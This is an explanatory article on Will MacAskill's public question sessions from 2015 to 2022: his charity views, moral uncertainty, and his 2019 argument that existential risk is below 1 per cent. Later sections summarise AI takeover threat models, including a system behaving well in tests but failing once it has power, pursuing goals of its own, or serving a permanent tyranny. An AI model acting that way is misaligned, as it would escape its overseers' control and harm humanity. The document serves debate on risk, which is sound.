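# Will MacAskill's Reddit AMAs and his other public question sessions, 2015 to 2022

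## The two Reddit sessions and what is known of them

William MacAskill is a Scottish moral philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He has twice taken questions from the public on Reddit, first in August 2015, when his book *Doing Good Better* came out, and again in 2022, for *What We Owe the Future*. His answers are not included here because Reddit's pages were not available as a source. Other sites record only when the sessions took place, how MacAskill introduced the first, and how the second fitted into a much larger publicity campaign.

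MacAskill was born in 1987. In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count*, an interview from June 2022, he traced effective altruism to his time as a graduate student, when the number of pressing problems in the world troubled him and he wanted to know how his time and money could make the most progress on them. According to his website, he co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, 80,000 Hours in 2011 and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. Giving What We Can encourages people to commit at least 10 per cent of their income to highly effective charities. 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, provides research and advice on doing good through one's career. His website also lists his years as an associate professor at Oxford, from 2015 to 2024, and his role as a co-founder of the university's Global Priorities Institute in 2017. By April 2022 he was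 also director of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, according to *William MacAskill*, a short biographical entry on the EA Forum.

When 80,000 Hours (2022) introduced him on its podcast that August, it counted *What We Owe the Future* as his third book. His second, *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is a co-written academic work on how to act when one does not know which moral theory is right. The other two are for general readers, and he held a Reddit session for each.

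Cause prioritisation, a term that recurs in all of MacAskill's public sessions, means comparing whole problems, such as global poverty and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), to decide which deserve money and work first. It differs from comparing two malaria charities, where the donor has already chosen the problem. In a TED talk featured on his website, MacAskill recommends problems that are large in scale, solvable and neglected. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the best opportunities, so later arrivals add less.

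MacAskill is now best known for longtermism, which *Announcing What We Owe The Future* (MacAskill, 2022) defined as the belief that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". The word "a" leaves room for other key priorities. Longtermism rests on the idea that people count morally whenever they live, and that most of the people who will ever live may still be to come.

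An existential risk is a risk of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. Human extinction would do this, but so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some people worry that AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, either because its developers fail to control it or because a small group uses it to take power permanently. Longtermists have an extra reason to care about such outcomes, since every later generation would also bear the loss. People who aren't longtermists can still worry about them because they might happen soon.

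### How an AMA works

AMA stands for "Ask Me Anything". The guest posts a short introduction, readers write questions underneath it, and the guest replies publicly in writing. On Reddit, readers also vote on questions and replies, and the popular ones move up the page. Guests commonly add proof of identity, such as a photograph or a message from a public account, since anyone can register under a famous name. Other sites have borrowed the format with small changes. When MacAskill appeared in 2015 on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products, his host announced a starting hour and invited questions in advance, according to the introduction in Product Hunt's *Doing Good Better*.

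An AMA appeals to an author with a new book because it takes only a few hours and reaches people who would never read a review. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Book Review* jokes, with a good deal of truth, that a book is an excuse for a publicity campaign, and uses *What We Owe the Future* as its prime example. On the day the book appeared, MacAskill published a post thanking the person who had joined his team to run the publicity. He explained that he was posting different purchase links in different media because a spread of booksellers helps a book onto the bestseller lists, and he invited readers to ask him anything.

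The guest chooses which questions to answer. MacAskill told readers in that 2022 post that at worst he would choose not to reply, and in *Ask Me Anything!* (2019) he apologised in advance for questions he would be unable to answer. So when a topic is missing from an AMA, it is hard to tell whether nobody asked about it, the guest ran out of time, or the guest preferred not to answer.

### The session of August 2015

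The date of the first Reddit session comes from a short notice that Evan Gaensbauer, a member of the effective altruism movement, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The forum dates his post to 3 August 2015, at 20:45 UTC. Gaensbauer wrote that the session was then under way and asked people to post their questions on Reddit rather than in the comments on his notice. The notice has three points and no comments.

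A second piece of evidence comes from MacAskill's invitation, which Gaensbauer copied into his notice. It ends with a link, labelled as proof, to a message on MacAskill's Twitter account. Each tweet has a long identifying number, and anyone can work out from it when the tweet went up. The leading binary digits count the milliseconds since a fixed instant in November 2010, and the last 22 digits hold technical information about the machine and the sequence. Dividing the number by 2²² and dropping the remainder therefore leaves only the time. For this tweet:

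- 628277924689375232 ÷ 2²² gives 149,793,130,085 milliseconds after the fixed instant.
- The fixed instant is itself 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds after the start of 1970, the usual zero point for computer clocks.
- The sum, 1,438,628,104,742 milliseconds, corresponds to 18:55:04 UTC on 3 August 2015.

The tweet went up an hour and fifty minutes before Gaensbauer's notice, on the same day. That was 11:55 a.m. in California and 2:55 p.m. in New York, so the session may have been due to begin on the hour, though this is a guess. The calculation dates only the proof, not the replies. MacAskill may have kept answering into the evening or come back the next day, but 3 August is a secure date for the session.

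In the invitation, MacAskill introduced himself as someone who believed in effective altruism and had made it his life's mission. He named his post at Oxford and two of his organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, but not the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wrote that the two together had over $400 million in lifetime pledges. Because a lifetime pledge is a promise about future income, this was mostly money that people intended to give over the coming decades. Someone who earns $50,000 a year for forty years and pledges a tenth of it has promised $200,000, so two thousand such pledges would total $400 million.

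MacAskill also said in the invitation that he gave everything he earned above $35,000 a year to the organisations he believed would do the most good, and that he planned to donate all his profits from the book. His rule was much stricter than the 10 per cent that Giving What We Can asked of its members, because it capped what he kept. On a salary of $70,000, it would mean giving away half. For readers who had never heard of him, this was probably the most striking thing in the invitation and an obvious subject for questions.

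He then suggested that people ask about which charities actually do good, how to do more good in a lifetime, effective altruism, social entrepreneurship, book publishing and academia, or anything else they had in mind. His suggestions did not include AI or future generations.

MacAskill did not bring up AI in the 2015 Reddit session, where he was addressing strangers to promote a book about charities and careers. Little can be concluded from this, because people in the movement were already arguing about AI that summer and he could have raised it. Two weeks before the session, Daniel Dewey had opened a thread on the EA Forum to collect questions for a panel on AI at the movement's San Francisco conference, and by the middle of August there were further posts on AI risk and on whether work on AI safety helps the world. *Media Coverage*, MacAskill's own list of press coverage, includes a Huffington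 Post report on that conference, published on the day of the Reddit session, with superintelligence in its headline. It also includes a podcast interview from that November with artificial intelligence in its title.

The invitation is good evidence of how MacAskill wanted to present himself and what he hoped people would ask, but it is very poor evidence of what they did ask, and it contains none of his replies. Its closing "whatever else" allowed questions on any subject, including AI, but only the thread can show whether anyone asked about it. MacAskill's press list does not help either. It covers the summer of 2015 closely, with three articles dated 3 August alone, but he did not include the Reddit session.

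### The session of 2022

There is even less evidence for the second session. David Nash compiles a monthly digest of effective altruism news, and the EA Forum dates his September 2022 edition to the first of that month. Its list of interviews and reviews of *What We Owe the Future* includes a "Reddit Ask Me Anything" and, separately, an "EA Forum Ask Me Anything", so these were two different events. The list is enough to establish that the Reddit session took place and was part of the book's publicity.

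Nash's list does not give the day of the session. The previous edition of *Monthly Overload of EA* (Nash, 2022) went out on 30 July and lists no Reddit session. If Nash was keeping up with events, the session fell between the two editions, which makes August by far the most likely month. The book came out in the United States on 16 August and in Britain on 1 September, according to Giving What We Can's August newsletter. A date close to the American launch would make sense, but Nash's list does not confirm one.

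The subreddit (Reddit board) is also unknown, which matters because different boards attract very different people. A large general board would have brought questions from people new to effective altruism, while a board for philosophers or followers of the movement would have brought narrower, better-informed questions.

Newsletters and announcements from those weeks do not give the session's date or subreddit. Giving What We Can told its readers about MacAskill's EA Forum session, his articles for the BBC and the New York Times and several of his podcast interviews, but did not mention Reddit. No EA Forum post from 14 to 16 August or from 24 to 27 August announces a Reddit session, although several people posted about the book on launch day. In 2015, a forum member had posted a separate notice about a Reddit session.

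One likely reason is that by 2022 an AMA was a small part of a large campaign. Nash's list has 28 entries, including Time, the New Yorker, the Guardian, the Atlantic and the podcasts of Ezra Klein and Tim Ferriss. The newsletter Future Matters reported that the book reached the New York Times bestseller list in its first week. In 2015 MacAskill had introduced himself to Reddit with a list of his credentials, but by 2022 many of the people asking questions could have already read a magazine profile of him.

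### Three sessions on other sites

MacAskill also held AMAs elsewhere, and his answers there can partly substitute for the missing Reddit answers. He answered questions about choosing a cause on Product Hunt in 2015, took questions on the EA Forum in August 2019, and returned to the Forum in August 2022 to discuss longtermism and AI, among other things. In all three, members of the public submitted written questions and no interviewer steered the conversation. Two of the three were part of the same book launches as the Reddit sessions. Product Hunt dates its launch of *Doing Good Better* to 13 August 2015, ten days after he appeared on Reddit, and he opened the 2022 Forum session on the day *What We Owe the Future* went on sale in America. His views on any large question are unlikely to have changed between sessions in the same launch.

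The comparison is weaker because the audiences differed. People on the EA Forum mostly knew the movement's arguments and often had a stake in its decisions, so they could ask MacAskill for a probability or press him on a technical point, and he could answer without explaining the terms. Product Hunt drew people interested in start-ups, and its host presented 80,000 Hours partly as a member of that summer's class at Y Combinator, the start-up investor. Of the three audiences, Product Hunt's was probably the most like Reddit's in knowing little about effective altruism beforehand.

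## The Product Hunt session of 2015: how to choose a cause

MacAskill's session on Product Hunt was short. Four people asked him six questions, a fifth congratulated 80,000 Hours on its place at Y Combinator, and he replied to everyone. The comments are undated, so the best evidence for the session's date is the book's launch on the site on 13 August. That is consistent with MacAskill having joined only in July, according to hunted.space, which keeps statistics on Product Hunt's users. The session was due to start at 1 p.m. Pacific time.

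### Cause-neutrality

One reader, Jeff Umbro, asked for the biggest takeaway from the latest book by Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about giving had drawn MacAskill into the subject. MacAskill picked cause-neutrality, which he also discusses in his own book. It means being willing to work on, or switch to, whichever cause lets one do the most good. Most people, he wrote, choose a cause out of personal passion and think about effectiveness only within it. He thought they could lose most of their impact this way, because even the best programmes against poverty in the United States "just aren't, in my view, going to compare" to the best ones against extreme poverty.

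He gave no figures in the session, but the book contains the reasoning. According to Giving What We Can's August 2015 review, MacAskill drew on research suggesting that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. By that rule, an extra $28,000 for an American who earns $28,000 does as much good as an extra $220 for a poor Indian farmer. The first sum is about 127 times the second. MacAskill uses the term "100x Multiplier" for the idea that people in rich countries can do at least a hundred times as much good for others as for themselves.

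The gap is smaller for poor Americans, who are the right comparison for his claim on Product Hunt. The world's poorest people are about 20 times worse off than those on the US poverty line, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. If that is a difference in income, the doubling rule makes a dollar worth about 20 times as much to them, so giving cash to poor Americans would achieve about 5 per cent of what the same cash could do abroad. This supports MacAskill's claim well for gifts of cash, but much less for campaigns to change laws or institutions, where a small budget might affect millions of people. He seems to have left room for such campaigns, since US criminal justice reform is one of the causes the book considers.

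Cause-neutrality also applies to causes that people choose out of grief. On the day of MacAskill's Reddit session, the Center for Global Development published a podcast with him, *Doing Good Is No Place for Emotion* (2015). He said on it that members of his family had died of cancer, and asked whether their deaths would have been any less tragic if they had died of something else.

The book compares causes by the three tests MacAskill uses in his TED talk: scale, neglectedness and tractability, or how solvable a problem is. Cancer and malaria show why scale alone is a poor guide. Cancer accounted for 7.6 per cent of the healthy life lost worldwide in the first edition, and malaria accounts for 1.9 per cent in *Updated References & Errata*, MacAskill's (2025) notes to the tenth-anniversary edition. According to the same notes, annual spending on treatment is $168 billion for cancer and about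 $1 billion for malaria. That is roughly $22 billion for each percentage point of healthy life lost to cancer, and under $0.6 billion for each point lost to malaria. The next dollar spent on malaria is therefore more likely to pay for something cheap and useful that nobody else has funded.

### Wells, schools, shoes and the charities he preferred

Another reader, Melissa Joy Kong, asked about organisations known for their marketing or their business models. MacAskill was glad to see business-minded people entering the field but unimpressed by the results. Charity: water builds wells and Pencils of Promise builds schools. The public can easily understand both, he wrote, but neither is the most effective programme of its kind. Children wear the shoes that the company TOMS gives away, but the shoes don't seem to improve their school attendance or self-esteem.

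These criticisms don't depend on cause-neutrality, since on MacAskill's account a donor who cared only about water or education would still do better with a different programme. The criticisms also differ in strength. He said that the shoes had no apparent effect on two outcomes, but only that the wells were second best. He cited no particular studies for these claims, though he did refer to a "massive body of scientific evidence" on doing good.

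Umbro then asked whether the few hundred dollars he gave each year to his friends' charity races were a smart use of his money. MacAskill suggested that the friends raise money for charities that GiveWell, a research organisation, recommends. He named four:

- Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated bed nets
- Deworm the World, which supports treatment for parasitic worms
- Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which works against a disease that one kind of parasitic worm causes
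- GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households

*Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's review of the book, reports MacAskill's estimate that a $3,400 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a life. A donor giving $300 a year would therefore save a life about every eleven years. At the $5,500 given for bed nets in the anniversary notes, it would be about every eighteen years.

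Two of the four charities treat worms, and the evidence for deworming was already disputed. That October, Leiter Reports' *More on "Effective [sic] Altruism"* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, quoted a doctor's letter to the London Review of Books. The doctor objected to MacAskill's claim that deworming did more for Kenyan schoolchildren's education than extra textbooks or teachers. The doctor wrote that the claim rested almost entirely on one study from 2004 and that later researchers had "debunked" the study, but defenders of effective altruism disputed that word.

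The doctor's objection matters a great deal to anyone who chose deworming for its effect on schooling. It matters less to someone who chose it for health, and it doesn't affect the case for nets or cash. The doctor's alternative, a decent and well-resourced school system, also doesn't address Umbro's question, which was what his few hundred dollars could do.

### Where he parted from Peter Singer

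The session's first question was where MacAskill's thinking differed most from Singer's. He started with two theoretical differences. Singer had historically thought that people's lives go well when they get what they prefer, while MacAskill leaned towards the view that good experiences are what matter. Singer had also treated moral statements as something like expressions of desire, but MacAskill thought they were attempts to describe facts. He added that he had heard Singer was coming round to his side.

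MacAskill's biggest difference with Singer concerned utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. He called Singer "a die-hard utilitarian". MacAskill thought the arguments for the theory were very strong, but he did not use it to guide his own choices. He believed, as he had argued in his doctoral thesis, that people should give weight to every moral view in which they have some confidence and choose the action that is the best compromise between those views. This left him with strong obligations to help others, but it also meant he would not kill one person to save a greater number.

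He described the idea behind this in a later interview with The Politic, *An Interview with William MacAskill, Founding Member of Effective Altruism*. He said that people have good methods for acting when they are unsure what will happen, and that they should treat moral uncertainty in basically the same way. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

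This example applies that method to moral theories, using invented numbers. Someone is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in a view on which killing an innocent person violates that person's rights. They must decide whether to kill one person to save five and, separately, whether to give $5,000 to a malaria charity instead of spending it on themselves. Each score compares doing the act with not doing it.

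| | Confidence | Kill one to save five | Give $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 60% | +4 | +1 |
| Rights-based view | 40% | −100 | +0.1 |
| Weighted total | | −37.6 | +0.64 |

This person should give the money and refuse to kill, which matches what MacAskill told Product Hunt's readers. Someone who followed whichever theory they found most likely would kill. With these scores, the compromise favours killing only when confidence in utilitarianism is above about 96 per cent.

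The −100 is the weak point, because utilitarians count wellbeing, the other view counts violations of rights, and neither theory provides a way to convert one into the other. If the violation scores −5 instead, the total for killing becomes +0.4 and the same person should kill. The method therefore explains how MacAskill could take utilitarianism very seriously and still refuse to kill, but his refusal depends on how much weight he gives the other views.

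### Extinction and AI

The long-term future came up only when Russ Frushtick asked which thinkers MacAskill admired. MacAskill named Derek Parfit first, then Singer, then Nick Bostrom. Parfit had argued that preventing human extinction is crucially important because of the enormous number of people who would otherwise never exist. MacAskill admired Bostrom for his research on how to handle the development of human-level AGI, "whenever we achieve it", and called this work incredibly important even if one disagrees with Bostrom's conclusions.

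MacAskill had known the work for some time. He later told 80,000 Hours that he had been part of the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. Yet all four charities he recommended to Umbro help people who are alive now. Nobody had asked him which cause he ranked first, and a question about sponsoring friends in races didn't call for a discussion of AGI. Still, he had just told the same readers that picking the wrong cause could lose them most of their impact, and the charities he then offered them all came from one cause.

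Catastrophic risks had a larger place in the book. Giving What We Can's reviewer lists six causes that MacAskill compares: extreme poverty, US criminal justice reform, international labour mobility, factory farming, climate change and global catastrophic risks. Leonard Kahn and Emily Ortiz (2019), reviewing the book for the journal *Philosophy in Review*, say it discusses extinction in its final third, and they mention hostile AI and asteroids among the threats. They also point to the disturbing consequence that, if future generations count, people might have to tolerate terrible suffering now to slightly reduce the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity.

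In November 2015 the podcaster Tim Ferriss asked MacAskill directly about AI. The show notes for Ferriss (2015), in *We want to disaggregate benefits and aggregate costs*, list MacAskill's thoughts on AI, then whether competition and the desire for wealth would override safe development, and then the existential threat he considered most worrying or most underrated. This part took about twelve minutes of an interview that ran well over two hours. Earlier, the two had spent about eight minutes on whether to help the poorest or invest in future generations.

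The podcast notes list topics and times but not MacAskill's answers. When MacAskill returned to the podcast seven years later, Ferriss (2022) recalled that pathogens had been the "number one highlight" of their earlier discussion of existential risk. MacAskill evidently spent more time on AI on the podcast than on Product Hunt, but it may not have been the threat he stressed most.

### Srinivasan's review and MacAskill's reply

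Srinivasan's review appeared in the London Review of Books on 24 September 2015. Halfway through the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, but she thought that the reasoning behind bed nets also led to much stranger conclusions. She drew on a journalist's report that talk of existential risk had dominated much of an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters that summer.

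Her example starts from Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humanity colonises space and learns to run human minds on computers. Suppose the estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that a donation reduces the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives.

Srinivasan wrote that this was a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people alive today. It is 10²¹ times that value by her own figures, so she understated the problem. This arithmetic makes almost any chance of preventing extinction, however remote, worth more than almost any help for people alive today. The −100 in the illustration above has a similar effect, because one very large number can determine the result of a calculation even when the theory or event behind it is unlikely.

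She suggested that the conclusion appealed to Silicon Valley because it flattered people who worked with computers. A member of the movement replied on the EA Forum, in *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, that the people around the Centre for Effective Altruism and GiveWell had started with other causes, mostly global poverty. The member said that hardly any of them had a background in technology, and that they came to support AI safety after years of engaging with the arguments. A commenter added that they wanted money for AI safety in particular, while Srinivasan had written about AI research in general. These corrections about motives and spending are fair, but they don't explain why anyone should trust a calculation that uses the number 10⁵².

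Srinivasan had a related doubt about smaller sums. MacAskill had valued an Oxford student's decision to enter politics at £8 million, based on the past odds of such students becoming MPs and the resources an MP controls. She asked how anyone could do the same for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, when both the chance of success and the value of the resulting world are unknown. An estimate for the revolutionary could be wrong by any amount. The student's figure has held up fairly well, and the anniversary edition, with MacAskill's corrections, puts it at £5.92 million.

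Srinivasan also thought MacAskill's impartiality left out something essential to ethics. In the book he describes visiting a hospital in Ethiopia that treated women with fistula, a childbirth injury, and hugging some of the patients. He later decided not to donate to the hospital's main charitable supporter, because he could help more people elsewhere and it was arbitrary that he had seen this problem up close. She replied that all human ties, including friendship and family, begin arbitrarily and still give people reasons to act. In her view, we should console a grieving friend because they are our friend, whatever else we could do with the time.

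This is a strong objection to utilitarianism, and MacAskill had told Product Hunt's readers weeks earlier that he did not live by it. His compromise could give some weight to personal ties. In the fistula case, though, he said favouring the women he had met would be unfair to those he could have helped more, so any weight the tie had did not change his decision.

Her broadest criticism was political. She argued that MacAskill ignored the deep sources of misery, among them debt, imperialism and the exploitation of labour, and that his movement tried to understand power only "to better align itself with it". According to the EA Forum post, the two had discussed her criticisms at length before she published them. MacAskill then replied in a letter to the editor, which he mentions in his press list but does not summarise.

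In his interview with The Politic, he said that the same criticism rested on a misunderstanding of what effective altruists do. He pointed to funding for immigration reform, criminal justice reform and macroeconomic policy, and to a grant he had recommended himself for an organisation working on voting reform. He added that 80,000 Hours was steering people towards careers in government and policy.

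MacAskill's examples show that some effective altruists engage in politics, which Srinivasan had already acknowledged. She had also accepted that nothing in their principles ruled out more radical change. But she doubted that people who judge each option by its measurable effect at the margin would ever choose to challenge the economic system as a whole, and everything on MacAskill's list is a reform within that system. The EA Forum post suggested deciding whether to go further by multiplying the value of a changed system by one's chance of bringing it about, then comparing the result with the next best use of one's time. Its author admitted that most effective altruists were unsure whether the value of a changed system was large.

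## The EA Forum session of 2019: a lower estimate of existential risk

On 14 August 2019, MacAskill opened an AMA on the EA Forum, partly as an experiment he hoped others would copy. He was spending the year researching *What We Owe the Future*, which he planned to write in 2020. He said it would complement a forthcoming book on existential risk by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher with whom he had founded Giving What We Can. Ord was writing about how likely various catastrophes were, while MacAskill wanted to make the philosophical case for future generations, much as Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals.

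Peter Hurford, a forum member, asked MacAskill what he had changed his mind about recently. Five days later MacAskill listed ten things. He asked people to read them as "casually said in conversation" and warned that he might soon change his mind again about many of them. The first drew the most attention. He had lowered his estimate of the total existential risk this century from something like 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

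The second change concerned "takeoff", a jump to much faster economic growth because of AI. He put the chance of a medium or fast takeoff in the next century at less than 10 per cent, and gave the example of AI making the world economy double in six months. At 3 per cent growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

He had also become more worried about war between great powers, and more doubtful that anyone knew how to influence the distant future. He was more drawn to trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is rather than in whether humanity has one. He also had second thoughts about the theory of moral uncertainty he had described on Product Hunt, though he didn't expect them to matter much in practice.

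The twentyfold drop in MacAskill's estimate mostly reflects a disagreement with his friend Ord, not any single discovery that had cut the risk. In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, a long podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill explained that the 20 per cent had come from deferring to Ord. He decided to reach his own figure when he started work on the book. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, gives Ord's published total as about one in six, with about ten percentage points of it from AI.

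### Why he expected AI to be gradual and safe

The forum member nonn wrote that a figure below 1 per cent seemed to require extreme confidence, either that AGI would not arrive this century or that it would go well by default. MacAskill answered on 29 August.

He began by writing that people have almost no evidence that they can predict the distant future well, though not much evidence that they can't. For short-term questions, the best method is to find similar past cases, assume things will continue much as before, and adjust only a little for the details of the case. He thought long-term forecasters should do the same, so he looked at how the past hundred, thousand and ten thousand years had gone.

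Applying this method to AI, he expected the automation of past centuries to continue. Machines often went from far below human level to far above it on a single task in a few years, but moving from one task to another, such as from chess to Go, took much longer because some tasks are vastly harder to automate than others. He therefore expected overall progress to be gradual.

He also expected AI systems to be narrow, because inventors mostly make specialised tools. A Swiss army knife, for example, is a worse knife, saw and bottle opener than the separate tools. Self-driving cars, which need somewhat more general abilities, had progressed slowly and still struggled with unusual situations.

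The Swiss army knife comparison in this part of his answer turned out to be a poor guide. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems are general-purpose models, and a single one can hold a conversation, complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day, and do advanced mathematics.

Finally, he argued that new technology is safe by default. He imagined BAE Systems, the British arms company, building a new type of bomb after critics had warned publicly that a bad design would kill everyone in the company and their families. He put the chance of the company blowing itself up at "certainly less than 1%", and probably less than 0.1%, even if it was racing Lockheed Martin to market. People badly want to stay alive, and he thought Americans alone would pay trillions of dollars to make sure AI didn't kill them.

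For a country of 300 million people, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to three million expected deaths. At $10 million per life, which is close to the value American regulators use, avoiding those deaths is worth $30 trillion.

The bomb example works because everyone at the company understands the danger and can test the design from a safe distance. AI developers might not believe the warnings, and a system that behaves well in tests could still fail once it has real power. A willingness to pay trillions only helps if the people in charge believe the danger is real. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, MacAskill allowed for one large exception, placing about 90 per cent of the remaining existential risk in wartime, when countries are most likely to do something incredibly stupid.

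### Why Yudkowsky and Bostrom persuaded him less

MacAskill later added a note to his answer because he feared he had seemed to ignore the best-known arguments for AI risk. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had described a machine that quickly goes from human-level ability to far beyond it and then pursues a badly chosen goal. MacAskill had become much less convinced by the case for such a sudden jump. He also struggled to apply their arguments to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that by then drove most progress in AI.

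He gave more detail in the Wiblin and Harris interview. In Bostrom's scenario, people give a command to an already extremely powerful agent, which carries it out too literally. With deep learning, developers start with a weak system and improve it in stages. They can watch how it behaves, turn it off and start again. These systems had also become quite good at vague concepts, such as what counts as a cat, so he doubted that an advanced one would misread instructions so crudely.

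He was also uneasy that many safety researchers had moved on to different arguments for the same conclusion. Some expected people to lose control gradually to many slightly misaligned systems. Others worried that training might produce a system with goals of its own, much as evolution produced humans who don't try to have as many children as possible. He said these arguments might be good, but nobody had yet published them in enough depth to justify a large change of view.

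Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who MacAskill had said in the AMA deserved more attention, had similar doubts. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but he still regarded AI safety and governance as high priorities. His position shows the limits of this criticism. The failure of a famous argument for a high risk is a good reason to stop believing in a 20 per cent risk, but lowering the estimate below 1 per cent takes further evidence.

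### What a figure below 1 per cent requires

Tobias Baumann, a researcher who broadly agreed with MacAskill, asked how the numbers fitted together. If total existential risk is below 1 per cent, then the risk from AI must be too. The risk of extinction from AI is the chance that transformative AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. (Transformative here means changing the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) With 10 per cent for each:

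0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

So someone who gives transformative AI a 10 per cent chance this century must give extinction less than a 10 per cent chance if it arrives. Other starting points impose different limits:

| Chance of transformative AI this century | Chance of extinction, given such AI, must be below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

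These limits are generous because they assume that pandemics, nuclear war and all other dangers add no risk. If those dangers contribute half a percentage point, every number in the right-hand column halves.

MacAskill declined to give his own two numbers because he didn't want to anchor himself to them. He did say he thought it very likely that AI would not be transformative this century, and very likely that it would not cause extinction if it was. Neither was much more likely than the other. If the two probabilities were equal, each would have to be more than 90 per cent.

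The table also shows how sensitive his estimate was to progress in AI. Someone who raises their probability of transformative AI from 10 to 90 per cent can keep their risk estimate below 1 per cent only by dividing the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe by about nine. The arguments about slow automation and narrow tools no longer support the low estimate, which then depends almost entirely on the claim that new technology is safe by default.

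A longer chain of steps can make a low figure look less demanding. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are then bad for humanity (p₃), and that initially good goals later go wrong and can't be corrected (p₄). The total is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

With every probability at 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent. With p₁ at 50 per cent, p₂ at 20 per cent and the other two at 5 per cent, it is just under 1 per cent. A person can think transformative AI is as likely as not and still agree with MacAskill's total, but only by giving each later step a low probability. The formula also leaves out one of the outcomes that worried him, a dictator using obedient AI to hold power forever.

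### The objections on the forum

The charge of overconfidence led to an exchange between Baumann and nonn. Baumann thought starting from even odds was a mistake, because events as transformative as the Industrial Revolution are very rare. nonn accepted that the chance of such an event in a random century should be put below 5 per cent, but argued that evidence can raise the figure quickly. In nonn's example, someone who had seen working engines, surplus food and large markets before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have given it more than 20 per cent. nonn thought that machines with superhuman skill at some difficult tasks, and computers approaching the scale of the brain, were comparable signs for AI.

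nonn's is the better argument. A low base rate is the right place to start, but MacAskill's method allowed only small adjustments for the details of AI, and the details were changing quickly.

In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Wiblin pressed the same objection, and MacAskill replied that killing everybody is extremely hard. The bubonic plague killed up to half the people in some places, and humanity recovered. MacAskill had similarly argued in the AMA that if a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people, about seven million would survive, roughly as many as lived before farming began, and they would inherit a great deal of knowledge and technology. Wiblin found the reply convincing for every danger except AI, which might hunt down survivors.

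Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, objected to the word "safe". Dai argued that a company's interest in survival protects against AI that kills everyone, but not against AI that slowly leads civilisation towards the wrong values. If extinction is unlikely, Dai said, longtermists should concentrate on dangers of the latter kind. MacAskill agreed that these were a real worry and that work on AI was plausibly a good way to influence them.

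This was a bigger concession than it looked, because existential risk covers more than extinction. MacAskill told Wiblin that he expected the future to have almost none of the value of the best possible future. If such a future counts as an existential catastrophe, his estimate should have been far above 1 per cent. The 1 per cent figure makes sense only as an estimate of the risk of extinction and similarly dramatic disasters.

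Another member, ofer, questioned the claim that the old arguments didn't fit deep learning. If developers end up with powerful models that are very good at optimising a given objective, ofer wrote, the main arguments in *Superintelligence* still apply. If the models don't optimise that objective, the danger might be worse. MacAskill did not reply. His interview answer about vague concepts deals with only part of the problem, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

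### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Leon Lang asked whether experts shared these views. MacAskill said he was far more optimistic than most people at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, but he thought people already worried about extinction were more likely to work there. He predicted that superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, would be closer to his view after hearing all the arguments, and he promised to change his mind if they weren't. He also cited Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the forecast was a 0.5 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of people would be dead by 2100.

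The Metaculus figure was weak support, because a catastrophe that kills 95 per cent of people might not be existential if the survivors could rebuild, and a permanent tyranny might be existential but kill hardly anyone. In March 2020 a forum member, Linch, also pointed out that one of their short comments had moved the site's median on a question about climate catastrophe from 24 to 10 per cent. The Metaculus figure has changed a good deal since. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a Metaculus-based estimate, as of March 2026, of 5 per cent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

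MacAskill was right about superforecasters. In a 2022 tournament close to the test he had proposed, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent.

The superforecasters' short-term forecasts about AI were poor, however. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review of the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had also given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

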